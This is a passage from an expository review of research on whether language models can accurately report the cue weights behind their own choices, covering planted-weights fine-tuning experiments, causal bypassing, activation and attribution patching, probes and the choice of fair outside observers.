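In another experiment, the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. Models had to predict a measure of how strongly they held the original belief and the one in the prompt. Classifiers given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", again matched or beat them. For the strength of the original belief, the classifier scored 50% against 46% for Llama 3 70B and 57% against 48% for Gemma 3 27B. The names probably indicated how common the facts were, which affects how strongly a model believes them.

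These results show that the tasks didn't require access to internal activity, not that the models lacked it. Similarly, the auditors' high self-insight could have come from textbook lessons. The classifier is a useful observer because it uses only the question, so anything it can predict can't be evidence that the model drew on its internal activity.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) used a task that an outside reader couldn't solve, because the conversation contained only one repeated sentence and a series of scores, with nothing to show what the scores measured. A model had to repeat the sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise its score, which the researchers calculated from its internal activity without telling it how. Four models showed no reliable control over the score. In one test, the sentences were emotionally neutral and the score depended on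 how positive the model's internal activity was. The measured positivity drifted upwards even when the researchers rewarded negativity or gave random scores. But the task tested whether models can change their internal states, and a model might be able to report a state that it can't change.

### Whether beating the observer is enough

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel think that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own processing instead of just using it to produce an answer. Self-simulation gives a model information that an outsider lacks. But a model that works out "Fuji" and reads off the "u" has represented a fact about a word, not necessarily anything about itself.

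One example of the problem comes from experiments in which researchers add a pattern to a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activity became unusually strong, and it would often be right without any understanding of what had happened.

Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they used the prompt to make the model obsessed with some topic, without altering its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could tell normal trials from altered ones, but they often reported these prompts as internal interventions. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from internal intervention. They seem to have detected something odd without identifying its source.

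How much this matters depends on why someone wants the report. A bank customer who asks whether their savings record affected a decision mainly needs a true answer, which accurate self-simulation could provide. Anyone claiming that the model monitors its own reasoning needs the stronger evidence. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Comparing the model's accuracy with an observer's can't settle whether the model does this kind of computation, so they also want evidence from inside the model.

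### Choosing a fair observer for a model

It is usually clear who counts as an outside observer of a person, but not of a language model, because anyone with the model's files can make an exact copy. Given the same prompt, the copy will give the same answers as the original, apart from random variation, so the original can't report its cue weights more accurately than the copy can. An exact copy is therefore no use as an outside observer, because asking it is equivalent to asking the judge.

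A statistician who can collect unlimited choices is no use as a comparison either, because an observer who fits the researchers' own equation to enough choices will beat any self-report. Singh and colleagues make this point about experiments in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to use random cue weights. Those models had privileged access compared with an observer who saw a single conversation, but not compared with one who could ask for thousands of choices.

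Song, Lederman and colleagues deal with this by limiting the observer's computation. By their definition, a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The principle is sensible, but nobody can test every method, so researchers have to pick some strong observers and say exactly what each one had available.

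A fair observer for cue weights would be a near-copy of the model being tested, with the same general abilities but a different policy. If researchers have fine-tuned a model to follow particular cue weights, the version from just before that training is a natural choice. They could first ask it to guess the weights from the question alone, which measures how accurate a guess based on general knowledge is. Then they could show it some of the fine-tuned model's choices and ask again. If the fine-tuned model has practiced reporting its weights, the observer should get the same amount of practice.

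The near-copy must learn about these choices as another model's, because if researchers fine-tune it to make the same choices itself, it may acquire the same policy and become a second judge. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests training a different model to predict the original model's responses, which avoids this problem as long as the observer learns to predict rather than imitate. But if the observer comes from a different family, any advantage for the original might again reflect differences between the models. Using both kinds of observer would help to show whether it does.

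A suitable observer is harder to find for a model that nobody has given a special policy, such as a general-purpose model screening loan applications. Closely related models probably weigh income and debt in much the same way, so they could describe its policy accurately by describing their own. Researchers should concentrate on cases where the models disagree, as Song and colleagues did in their grammar experiment by leaving out sentence pairs on which more than 95% of models gave the same answer.

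Researchers could also report how many choices a statistical observer needs to match the accuracy of the model's self-report. The number may be small. Suppose a judge rates cases using five uncorrelated cues, with weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, and the weighted sum explains 64% of the variance in the ratings. By a rough calculation, a regression on only a dozen ratings would estimate weights that correlate about .8 with the true ones. Choices between two options carry less information than ratings, so the observer would need more of them, but researchers can easily collect hundreds from a model. A self-report is more valuable when researchers don't know which cues to vary, because a regression can't estimate the weight of a cue that nobody thought to include.

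## Training known weights into a language model and asking it to report them

An outsider can often guess a judge's weights when the judge weighs cues in the usual way. Plunkett and colleagues trained random weights into the models they tested because general knowledge doesn't help anyone guess those.

### Knowing which way a model leans

They adapted the method from a simpler experiment. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 500 choices like the one between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100. They trained one copy of each model on examples in which the riskier option was always the answer, and another on the same questions with the answers flipped. None of the examples contained the word "risk".

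They then asked the models to describe their attitude to risk in one word. The risk-seeking GPT-4o answered "bold" 54% of the time and otherwise nearly always "aggressive" or "reckless". The risk-averse model always answered "cautious", while the original GPT-4o most often answered "balanced".

The training also affected how the models described other people. When the researchers asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the risk-seeking models tended to call her a risk-taker too, though less strongly than they did themselves. Adding examples in which six other people made ordinary choices almost completely removed this effect, even for people not in the examples.

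Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of hidden cues. The researchers trained GPT-4o to steer conversations towards one of two secret words, depending on a code number in the user's message. The model gave a probability of .95 to the statement that its behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message. But models trained on the same codes, with no link between code and word, gave it .75, so a "yes" from a single model would be weak evidence. The models trained with the link had some idea that a cue mattered, but they couldn't answer when the researchers named the secret word and asked which code went with it.

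Knowing that you lean towards risk means knowing the sign of one weight, whereas Plunkett and colleagues asked models for the numerical values of five weights at a time.

### How the researchers planted the weights

The experiment began with 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of choice between options that differed in five attributes. Jason Bourne, for example, chose between central vacuum systems that differed in suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose length and filtration.

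For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. More of an attribute made an option better if its weight was positive and worse if it was negative. Because the weights were random, Jason Bourne could prefer a weak, noisy vacuum cleaner. The researchers worked out which option the weights favoured in 50 pairs per character, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the resulting 5,000 choices. Each example contained a description of the two options and the answer, A or B, but not the weights.

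Plunkett and colleagues estimated the captured weights from new choices and found that they differed slightly from the planted ones. The researchers suggest that the models kept some common sense after training, such as the expectation that people prefer a larger flat. They therefore compared the models' reports with the captured weights, which is the right comparison because a model that has learned a policy imperfectly should describe the policy it follows.

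To collect the reports, they asked the models "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions".

The characters served to keep the 100 policies apart and to avoid a clash with earlier training that teaches chatbots to deny having preferences. But they make it less clear that the reports are self-reports, since a model could learn that Jason Bourne likes noisy vacuum cleaners in the same way it learned he is a spy. Betley and colleagues had found signs that models take in new information about an invented persona more easily than about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues later ran similar experiments without characters and got similar results, so the characters probably aren't essential to the effect.

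### What the controls rule out

The weights were random, so common sense can't be the main source of an accurate report. The training examples never stated the weights, so the model can't be repeating a sentence it has read. It also reported the weights in a fresh context window, where it couldn't look back over its own choices.

The researchers also compared the captured weights with reports the models gave before the preference training. If the captured weights were still partly conventional, a model could guess some of them without that training, and this comparison accounts for such guesses. The model before preference training is also close to the fair observer described earlier, although it saw none of the choices.

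No psychologist could run the whole experiment on people. John and Edwards did teach nine students an arbitrary set of weights for pricing diamonds. But the students remembered the diamonds and the feedback, and could have worked out the weights from those memories, or formed a theory while learning and recited it afterwards. A psychologist can't erase the memories before asking for the weights, or expect one student to learn 100 separate policies and keep them straight. Nor can a psychologist question a student both before and after the training without the first interview affecting the second. With a model, researchers can avoid this last problem by keeping a copy of the original and questioning it separately.

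### How accurate the reports were

The table gives the correlations between reported and captured weights.

| Weights and stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, reports from the untrained model | .10 | −.01 |
| Planted weights, after training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Planted weights, after practice at reporting | .74 | .75 |
| Unplanted weights, before practice at reporting | .46 | .40 |
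| Unplanted weights, after practice at reporting | .71 | .70 |

The first two rows contain the main result. Each model had 500 planted weights to report, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference between .54 and .10. Training on choices alone had given the models information about their weights that they could report as numbers.

For the third row, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, because one character's weights can't be inferred from another's. Plunkett and colleagues call this introspection training but don't claim that the models were introspecting.

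The last two rows come from 100 characters who did not appear in the training examples. To choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, a model had to rely on its own idea of what he would like. Training models to report planted weights also improved their reports of the unplanted weights behind these choices.

That improvement is more impressive as a training result than as evidence of self-knowledge. The weights for the new characters weren't random, so the most important control is missing. A model that thinks Jean Valjean would want cheap cereal can choose the cheap one and report a large weight on price without observing how it chose. Another model with the same idea of Jean Valjean could give the same report.

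The same data allow a simple check for privileged access. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both made choices and gave reports for the 100 new characters, so each model's reports could be correlated with the other's captured weights. If GPT-4o-mini's reports matched GPT-4o's choices as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, there would be no sign of privileged access. If they matched less well, the reason could be that GPT-4o-mini is the less capable model. Comparing GPT-4o's reports with GPT-4o-mini's choices would help address this, because the stronger model would then be the observer.

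### Signs and sizes

A model that knows nothing about the sizes of the weights could still produce a correlation of .54, even though that sounds like moderately good knowledge.

Suppose the captured weights $w$ are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a model's report $s$ is simply 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. Both average zero, so their correlation is

$$r=\frac{E[ws]}{\sigma_w\sigma_s}=\frac{E|w|}{\sigma_w}=\frac{1/2}{1/\sqrt{3}}\approx .87$$

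Now suppose the model gets the sign right with probability $p$, whatever the size of the weight. Every wrong sign cancels a right one, and the correlation becomes

$$r=(2p-1)\times .87$$

When $r$ is .54, $p$ is about .81, so a model that reported every weight as either 50 or −50, with the correct sign 81% of the time, would do as well as GPT-4o did before it was trained to report its weights. To match GPT-4o-mini's $r$ of .50, such a model would need the correct sign 79% of the time.

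Here are some other reports that a model could give, and how they would score.

| Sizes in the report | Signs right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 1.00 |
| Squeezed into the range from 35 to 65 | 100% | .94 |
| All equal | 100% | .87 |
| Upside down, so that 90 becomes 10 and 10 becomes 90 | 100% | .50 |
| Exact | 77% | .54 |
| All equal | 81% | .54 |
| Exact | 50% | .00 |

The model in the second row reports its weights as much more equal than they are. It reports an attribute it barely uses at 35 and its most important one at 65, yet it still scores .94. In the fourth row, a model that reported large weights as small and small weights as large would match GPT-4o-mini's actual score as long as it got every sign right. A model that reported every size exactly but guessed the signs would score zero.

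These figures depend on the weights being uniformly distributed, which fits the planted weights better than the captured ones. If the captured weights followed a bell curve, a report containing only signs would correlate with them at most .80, and GPT-4o would need to get 84% of the signs right to reach .54. It would need fewer if its mistakes fell mostly on small weights, which seems likely. With uniform weights, for example, a model that knew the sign of every weight above 61 or below −61 and guessed the rest would reach .54 with only 69% of its signs right.

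So the published correlations can't show whether language models overstate minor cues. The planted policies aren't well suited to testing this either, because few of them have one dominant cue. Five random sizes between 0 and 100, ranked from largest to smallest, average about 83, 67, 50, 33 and 17, which gives the largest cue about a third of the total, whereas the hypothetical loan officer gave income 60%. A better test for the classic human error would plant steeper weights, such as 80, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and measure how many points the model gives to the last four.

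Better use of signs may also explain much of the improvement from practice. The model had to report how heavily it had weighted each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100, but the question didn't explain what a negative number meant. Suppose a model has learned that Jason Bourne strongly prefers quiet machines. It could reasonably report a weight of 90 on noise, because noise matters a lot to him, and the analysis would count this as a large error. Training on correct reports for fifty characters would teach the model what a minus sign meant. If the model knew nothing about the sizes of the weights, going from 81% to 93% correct signs would be enough to raise the correlation from .54 to .74. The gain on unplanted weights could have the same cause, since a convention learned on one set of characters applies to another.

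This is a guess, but it is easy to test. If practice mainly taught the model the sign convention, most of the improvement should come from negative weights that it had previously reported as positive. Explaining the minus sign in the original question should then produce much of the gain without further training.

### The comparison with people

Plunkett and colleagues conclude that language models can report their weights about as accurately as people can, citing Morris and colleagues' correlation of about .80 as the highest observed in people. Ashton's auditors had already averaged .89, but the bigger problem is that the human and model correlations measure different things.

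The human figure is an average of correlations calculated within each person, over nine attributes of a home. The model figure is a single correlation over hundreds of weights from many characters, with random signs. This difference matters when judges don't know the sizes of their weights. A judge with five positive weights might report that all five cues matter equally. The correlation for that judge is undefined because the stated weights don't vary. But if the weights had random signs, and many such judges reported the signs correctly while still rating all cues as equally important, the pooled correlation would be about .87.

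People choosing a home mostly agree that more space is good and more rent is bad, so knowing these directions doesn't help us much to understand how a particular person chooses. A coin toss set the direction of each planted weight, so a model that reports one correctly has shown that it learned something. Reporting the directions correctly raises the pooled correlation a lot, as it should, but the human studies were mostly about whether people know how much each cue counts.

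The models in this comparison were also trained on dozens of worked examples of accurate reports before giving their own, while Morris and colleagues' participants were not. The closest match to a person describing familiar tastes is a model describing its unplanted preferences before any practice at reporting. The correlations there were .46 and .40, but these are pooled too, so they don't show that people are better.

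A fair comparison would score people and characters in the same way. For each, the researcher could count how many reported weights have the correct sign, then compare the sizes separately.

### What a reanalysis could show

Researchers could answer much of this from the experiment's public data, without any new training. They could start by counting how many signs each model got right, separately for large and small captured weights.

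The second would be to shuffle the sizes. For each character, the researcher would keep the sign of every reported weight, randomly reassign the five sizes among the attributes, and recalculate the pooled correlation. The average over many repetitions would show how well the model would score if it matched sizes to attributes by chance. If the real correlation is .54, a shuffled average of .53 would mean the model's reports contained almost no information about relative size, while an average of .45 would mean they contained some.

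To look for flattening, the researcher would ignore the signs and convert each character's captured and reported sizes into shares of 100, because the training choices show only the relative sizes of the weights. The slope of reported shares on captured shares would show any flattening, as it did for the loan officer. A slope of 0 would mean the reports contained no information about size.

Noise in the captured weights lowers the slope, as it did in the human studies, and makes near-zero weights look larger than they are when absolute values are taken. The researcher could estimate both effects by simulating a model that reports its weights perfectly and makes the same number of choices as the real model, then measuring the slope. The researcher can conclude that the real model flattened its weights in its reports only if its slope is clearly below the simulated one.

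This analysis would be worth doing before anyone trains models to report their weights on a larger scale. Someone checking a loan model for bias might only need to know that age counts against applicants, but would need the sizes of the weights to tell whether age matters more than income.

### Whether the weights cause the report

Even a report that got the sign and size of every weight right might have no connection to the process that makes the choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this. They didn't test whether the models introspect, and they point out that fine-tuning the models on choices might also have taught them to describe those choices accurately.

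Two of the researchers, Morris and Plunkett, developed the point into a general objection in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025). They start from the requirement of grounding, which is that a model should report a state because it is in that state. Researchers test for grounding by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too. Causal bypassing occurs when this intervention changes the report by a route that doesn't go through the state.

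Suppose training makes a model choose risky options and also stores the fact "I am risk-seeking". If the model then reports that it is risk-seeking, the report will be true, but the model would still give it if it stopped taking risks. Betley and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results, suggesting that the behaviour and the report may be "two different effects of the same training data".

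This is a serious problem for the planted-weights design because the training data contain nearly everything a model needs to describe the weights accurately. By a rough calculation, a regression on 50 error-free choices with five attributes would recover weights that correlate above .9 with the planted ones. A model that extracts this information during training could store it twice, once in a form that drives its choices and once as something like a note about Jason Bourne. A fresh context window would not remove that note, because it would be stored in the model's parameters.

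Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the design with another family of models and found that accurate reports emerged much later in training than accurate choices. This delay could occur because the models learned to choose and to report separately, or because they learned the weights first and only later stored them in a form they could report.

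The reports of unplanted weights can't come from notes stored during fine-tuning, because nobody had fine-tuned the models on those 100 characters' choices. But the models' original training could have given them beliefs about a character such as Jean Valjean that shape both the choice of cereal and the report. Common sense of this kind can't explain the reports of planted weights, but stored notes can, so neither experiment makes up for the other's weakness.

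Changing a model's policy with a second round of training doesn't solve this problem. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o predicted its altered behaviour, but the training that altered the behaviour could also have updated a stored description of it.

Morris and Plunkett argue that researchers need a change that alters the internal state but couldn't plausibly produce an accurate report except through that state. They originally thought an experiment by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, met this standard. Lindsey added the pattern for text in capital letters to the internal activity of the company's model Claude, then asked Claude whether it had received an injected pattern. Capital letters have nothing to do with injection, so the pattern shouldn't lead directly to a "yes". Morris and Plunkett later added a note that even this experiment might not meet the standard.

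A stored description may be all that an auditor needs for a policy that never changes, provided the description is true. Morris and Plunkett argue, however, that training can't store a description for every situation a model will meet, so a report that depends on the actual process is more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar ones. Their argument is plausible, but the planted-weights experiments don't test it, because the model had practised every planted policy. A direct test would disable the trained preference inside the model and then ask for the weights again. If the model no longer chose noisy vacuum cleaners for Jason Bourne but still reported that he liked them, its report would have come from a stored description and not from the preference itself.

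## Looking inside the model for the source of the report

Plunkett and colleagues observed only their models' choices and reports. Researchers who have a model's files can also record the internal states behind each answer, switch off parts of the model, or replace one internal state with another and run the same prompt again. These methods, which psychologists can't use on human judges such as stockbrokers, could show whether a choice and a report come from one stored preference or from two separate products of the same training.

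A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word, and these numbers are its internal state at that layer. Each layer works only on the results of earlier layers, so information that first appears at layer 50 can't affect what the model does at layer 40 unless the model generates text and then processes that text as input.

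*PatchLens* (2026) explains the basic experiment, called activation patching, using two example sentences. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the model's internal state at one layer and one word of the Eiffel Tower sentence, then inserts it at the same place while the model processes the Colosseum sentence. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that state carried the information that distinguishes the two landmarks; if not, the information was somewhere else.

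The same approach can test whether a report is grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes. Atkinson and colleagues use "introspection" only for reports that are both accurate and grounded.

### Accurate reports that ignore what they describe

This test is easiest when the thing reported is a single number, such as the activation of a neuron (one of the simple units in a layer), which researchers can overwrite exactly. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, researchers trained models to report the activation of one of their own neurons at a given word. After ordinary training, the reports correlated strongly with the real activations on new text.

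The researchers then overwrote the neuron with random values and left the text unchanged. For neurons in late layers, the reports mostly stopped tracking the activation, apparently because the models had learned to predict it from the surrounding text. Some reports about neurons in early layers did follow the random values, with correlations as high as .86. So the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett warned about happens, and ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal it.

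The problem became much smaller when the researchers also overwrote the neuron during training and taught the models to report the new value, but only for the neurons and layers included in training. A cue weight is also much harder to overwrite than an activation, because nobody knows in advance which numbers inside the model hold it.

### Choices first, accurate reports later

Atkinson and colleagues looked for the source of reports about planted weights. They trained five open models from the Qwen3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, each on choices for 100 characters. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to each layer. Researchers can remove an adapter from some layers and keep it in others.

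They estimated the captured weights from the probabilities the model gave to A and B in 16 choices per character, and averaged 24 reports to get the stated weights. The table shows the results for two saved copies of the 32-billion-parameter model from the same training run.

| Saved copy | Planted and captured weights | Captured and stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | .82 | .25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | .92 | .83 |

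At the earlier checkpoint, the model had largely learned to choose as the characters would but couldn't describe how. By the later one, it could do both, although its training had included no reports. The researchers calculated a correlation for each character and averaged them instead of pooling the data. As in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, though, reports that gave only the right signs could score about as well, so the .83 correlation doesn't show that the model knew the relative sizes of its weights.

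Before any of this training, all the models except the smallest gave reports that matched their choices moderately well, probably because they used common sense for both. Training on random weights changed the choices, and the reports no longer matched them. In the comparison of model sizes, every model learned to choose well, but only the largest began to recover its earlier accuracy at reporting.

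The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations. Reports unrelated to the planted weights should give an average correlation of about zero, so these models seem to have learned something that pushed their reports in the wrong direction. For example, if Jason Bourne's weights favoured noisy vacuum cleaners, such a model would tend to report that he liked quiet ones. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

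Accurate reports don't always lag behind accurate choices. When the researchers repeated the training with Google's Gemma-4 models, either choices and reports grew more accurate together or the reports stayed poor. Only runs with the larger model, which has 31 billion parameters, became accurate at both choosing and reporting. A theory of the lag would therefore have to explain why it appeared in one family of models and not in another.

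### Where the model stores the weights

The 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers. To find which ones held the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from the first layer, then the first two, and so on. After each removal, they measured how well the choices and reports still matched the planted weights. They then repeated the process starting with the last layer. The removals affected the later checkpoint, which reported accurately, five or six layers earlier than the one that reported inaccurately. Its preferences seemed to have moved to earlier layers.

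That suggests an explanation for the delay. During its original training, the model learned ways to put preferences into words. If these operate around the middle of the network, a preference stored in later layers can still affect the choice between A and B, but too late for the model to turn it into a report.

But the model also changed in other ways between the two checkpoints, so the researchers tested the explanation by controlling which layers could store a model's preferences. They used the 14-billion-parameter model, which couldn't report accurately when all 40 of its layers had adapters. With adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still chose well and its reports were markedly more accurate.

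A smaller adapter might have helped for some other reason, so the researchers also tried training only later layers. The correlations between captured and stated weights were then about zero or negative. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of checkpoints, because the researchers controlled where the learning happened. It doesn't explain why the largest Qwen3 model's preferences moved to earlier layers even when training wasn't restricted to those layers.

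The reverse experiment also helps explain the negative scores. They could have arisen by chance if the models kept reporting common-sense weights and the random weights happened to run against common sense. In that case, all the versions with adapters only on later layers should have scored about the same, because the researchers tested them on the same characters. But some scored near zero and others below it, so the training probably did change the reports. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the smaller models store only a late form of the preference, which distorts the report.

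When the 32-billion-parameter model could reason in writing before it reported, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. This fits the storage explanation, because whatever the model writes goes back in at the first layer and becomes available to all the others. But the model might instead have imagined some choices in writing and worked out the weights from them, as an outside observer would. The researchers tested only one training run this way, and accuracy scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

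### Whether choices and reports use the same parts

If a model uses one stored preference both to choose and to report, the same parts of its adapter should matter for both tasks. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on 32 pairs of small new adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same examples, but the researchers built one on the earlier checkpoint and the other on the later one. All 64 resulting models chose accurately. Those built on the later checkpoint also reported accurately, with correlations above .9, while the others' reports had correlations below .3.

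Testing each part with activation patching would be slow because each one needs a separate run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Attribution patching is a faster approximation. The researchers turned the new adapter up from off to fully on in seven steps. At each step, they calculated how sensitive the model's output was to a small change in each part, then multiplied this by what the part was contributing. They averaged the results over the steps to estimate how much each part matters.

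They did this once for choices and once for reports, which gave two lists of scores, $a$ and $b$, for each model. They then compared the lists using cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Suppose an adapter has three parts, with importances of 4, 1 and 0 for choosing. If their importances for reporting are 4, 2 and 0, the similarity is .98. If their importances for reporting are instead 0, 1 and 4, the similarity is .06.

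| | Models with accurate reports | Models with inaccurate reports |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | .34 | .08 |
| Standard deviation | .26 | .10 |
| Most important layer for choices | 38 | 49 |
| Most important layer for reports | 38 | 38 |

In the models with inaccurate reports, the layer that mattered most for choosing came 11 layers after the one that mattered most for reporting. In the other models, the same layer mattered most for both tasks. The comparison didn't require anyone to read the reports, so in principle it could work on reports in a language or code that nobody understands.

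Attribution patching can be wrong, though. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with exact patching in two models that control robots. In one model, the two methods' results correlated at .946. In the other, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for a change whose real effect was negative.

Atkinson and colleagues therefore checked their estimates with a real intervention. They ranked the pieces of each adapter by importance for one task, switched on only the top-ranked pieces, and tested the model on the other task. The models with inaccurate reports needed 8 to 12 times as many pieces to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that the two tasks share more machinery in the models that report accurately.

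The score is much less useful for judging an individual model. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one only about 82% of the time. A high score is fairly convincing evidence of accuracy in this setting, because inaccurate reporters rarely score high. But many accurate reporters also score low, so a low score is weak evidence of inaccuracy.

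In addition, every accurate reporter came from the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one from the earlier checkpoint, so the similarity score might reflect some other difference between the checkpoints. Having 32 pairs doesn't rule this out, because they all share the same two starting points.

The researchers also ran a test that avoids this problem. Using only the earlier checkpoint, they compared the 100 characters to see whether the model reported more accurately on those with higher similarity scores. The correlation was .197, with a 95% interval from .006 to .375. Noise probably lowered it, since each character's accuracy is calculated from just five weights, but the evidence that the method works within a single model is weak.

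Sharing suggests that the model doesn't store separate information about Jason Bourne just for reports, which was the main worry about planted weights. But sharing doesn't show that the model observes how it chooses. The model may use the same stored preference twice, once to choose and once to report. The report would then be grounded in the preference, but it might not meet a stricter definition of introspection, which requires the model to represent something about its own processing. All of this evidence also comes from small adapters trained on choices that follow a weighted sum of five attributes, a much simpler policy than most real judges have.

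### What a model represents and what it answers

A model may report its cue weights inaccurately because it has no usable information about them when asked, or because it has the information but doesn't use it in the answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) separated these failures in models that judged texts. The models never reported their cue weights, so the results don't measure self-insight, but the method could help explain why a self-report is wrong.

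Laubrock divides the judge's side of Brunswik's lens model into two steps. In the first, the language model turns the cues in a text into an internal state. In the second, it turns that state into an answer. With human judges, researchers see only the cues and the final judgment, so they can't tell which step went wrong. With a language model, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from the internal state. If the probe succeeds and the model's own answer is wrong, the problem is probably in the second step.

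In Laubrock's study, six open models with 4 billion to 12 billion parameters judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The scores convert to the percentage of pairs, each with one AI text and one human text, that a judge puts in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. Typical probes ordered 83% of pairs of short chat messages correctly, 97% of newspaper pairs and nearly all pairs of textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly much closer to 50%, and some were well below it. One version of Qwen3 ordered only 24% of the newspaper pairs correctly.

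Laubrock also used regression to capture the models' policies for the chat messages. Most of the models that had been through post-training, the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant, treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although both were more common in the messages written by humans.

Post-training made the judgments worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average decline was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 41% of pairs correct, although individual results depended heavily on how Laubrock worded the question. With negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training improved the judgments of two of the models.

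| Model | Probe | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 | 100% | 27% | 100% |

The probes separated true from false statements perfectly both before and after post-training, so the models had the information at both stages. Post-training changed whether they used it in their answers.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Laubrock also swapped internal states between versions of the same model. Before post-training, Apertus ordered 62% of the pairs of textbook summaries correctly, but its accuracy fell to 49% after the first stage of post-training. Replacing the later version's internal states for the text with the earlier version's, halfway through the network, left accuracy at 47%. Doing the same for the question after the text raised it to 61%. By that layer, the damage was in how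 the model used the text to answer the question.

The two steps don't always separate this neatly. In earlier layers of Apertus, the states for the text carried part of the decline. With negated statements, OLMo 2's states for the statement carried up to 82% of the improvement at one layer. Post-training had therefore changed the first step too.

Laubrock then trained OLMo 2 on about 2,000 news texts with correct labels. The model then ordered about 94% of the newspaper pairs and 84% of the textbook pairs correctly, compared with roughly half after training on random labels. On chat messages, it ordered only 34% of pairs correctly, although probes could still distinguish AI messages from human ones about as well as before. The model had learned to use signs that work for news but usually give the wrong answer in chats.

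Practice at reporting improved the models' accuracy in the planted-weights experiment, but it may likewise have changed only how they expressed information they already had. Laubrock's result is a reason to test such models on quite different decisions before trusting their reports.

Atkinson and colleagues' earlier checkpoint would be a good model to probe. Researchers could train a probe to predict the captured weights from the model's internal states as it prepares a report, then test the probe on characters left out of its training. If the probe succeeded, the information was present in the model's internal states but missing from its report. If the probe failed, the information may not have been available in that prompt, as the storage explanation suggests, or the probe may have been too simple to find it.

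### What regression could not settle

Ogilvie and Carruthers object that the knowledge expressed in an accurate report may have played no part in the decision. With a model, researchers can test this by changing the knowledge and seeing whether the decision changes. Collecting more ratings from Hoffman's judges could not have answered the objection or shown how the judges produced their ratings.

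Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, examined the internal states of models that had received a suggested answer to a problem. In some logic tasks, the models used 93% to 100% of the suggestions that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. In a Llama model, the researchers could read the verdict on a suggestion from the internal states, but pushing those states towards acceptance or rejection had effectively no effect on the decision. The same kind of push did affect the decision in a Gemma model. When the researchers changed an answer by altering the internal states, the model's stated verdict could change afterwards to match, in which case the verdict would not have caused the answer.

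The clearest results come from experiments in which researchers change a model's internal state and its report stays the same. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added a pattern associated with pain to models' internal activity. A probe could detect the pattern at the point where the models formed their reports, but the models didn't report it. A report of feeling nothing was therefore no evidence that the pattern was absent, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with feeling pain.

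A change that affects both the choice and the report has more than one possible explanation. Suppose a researcher takes the internal state from a prompt about a character who likes quiet vacuum cleaners and inserts it into a prompt about Jason Bourne. If the model now chooses a quiet vacuum cleaner for Bourne and reports that he likes quiet ones, a single preference may have produced both answers. But the inserted state might only have identified the other character. The model could then have used one piece of stored information about that character to make the choice and a separate piece to write the report.

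Failure to find an effect isn't always conclusive either, because other parts of a model can compensate when researchers disable one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that several circuits may produce the same behaviour, or that an intervention may create internal states that never occur naturally. Researchers can reduce these risks by also patching unrelated states and repeating the test on new prompts.

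These methods also don't replace captured weights. Atkinson and colleagues needed a regression on the models' choices to know which reports were accurate. Their similarity score shows where two computations overlap, but not which rule they follow. A model could use the same parts to choose and to report, and still report a weight of 60 as 35.

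## Removing one piece of information and checking what the model names

Researchers can patch a model's internal states only if they have its files, which the companies behind the most capable models rarely release. A removal test needs only the model's answers. The researcher asks a question with extra information, such as a user's guess at the answer, then asks it again without that information in a fresh context window. If the answer changes, the information affected it, and the researcher checks whether the model named that information when explaining its first answer.

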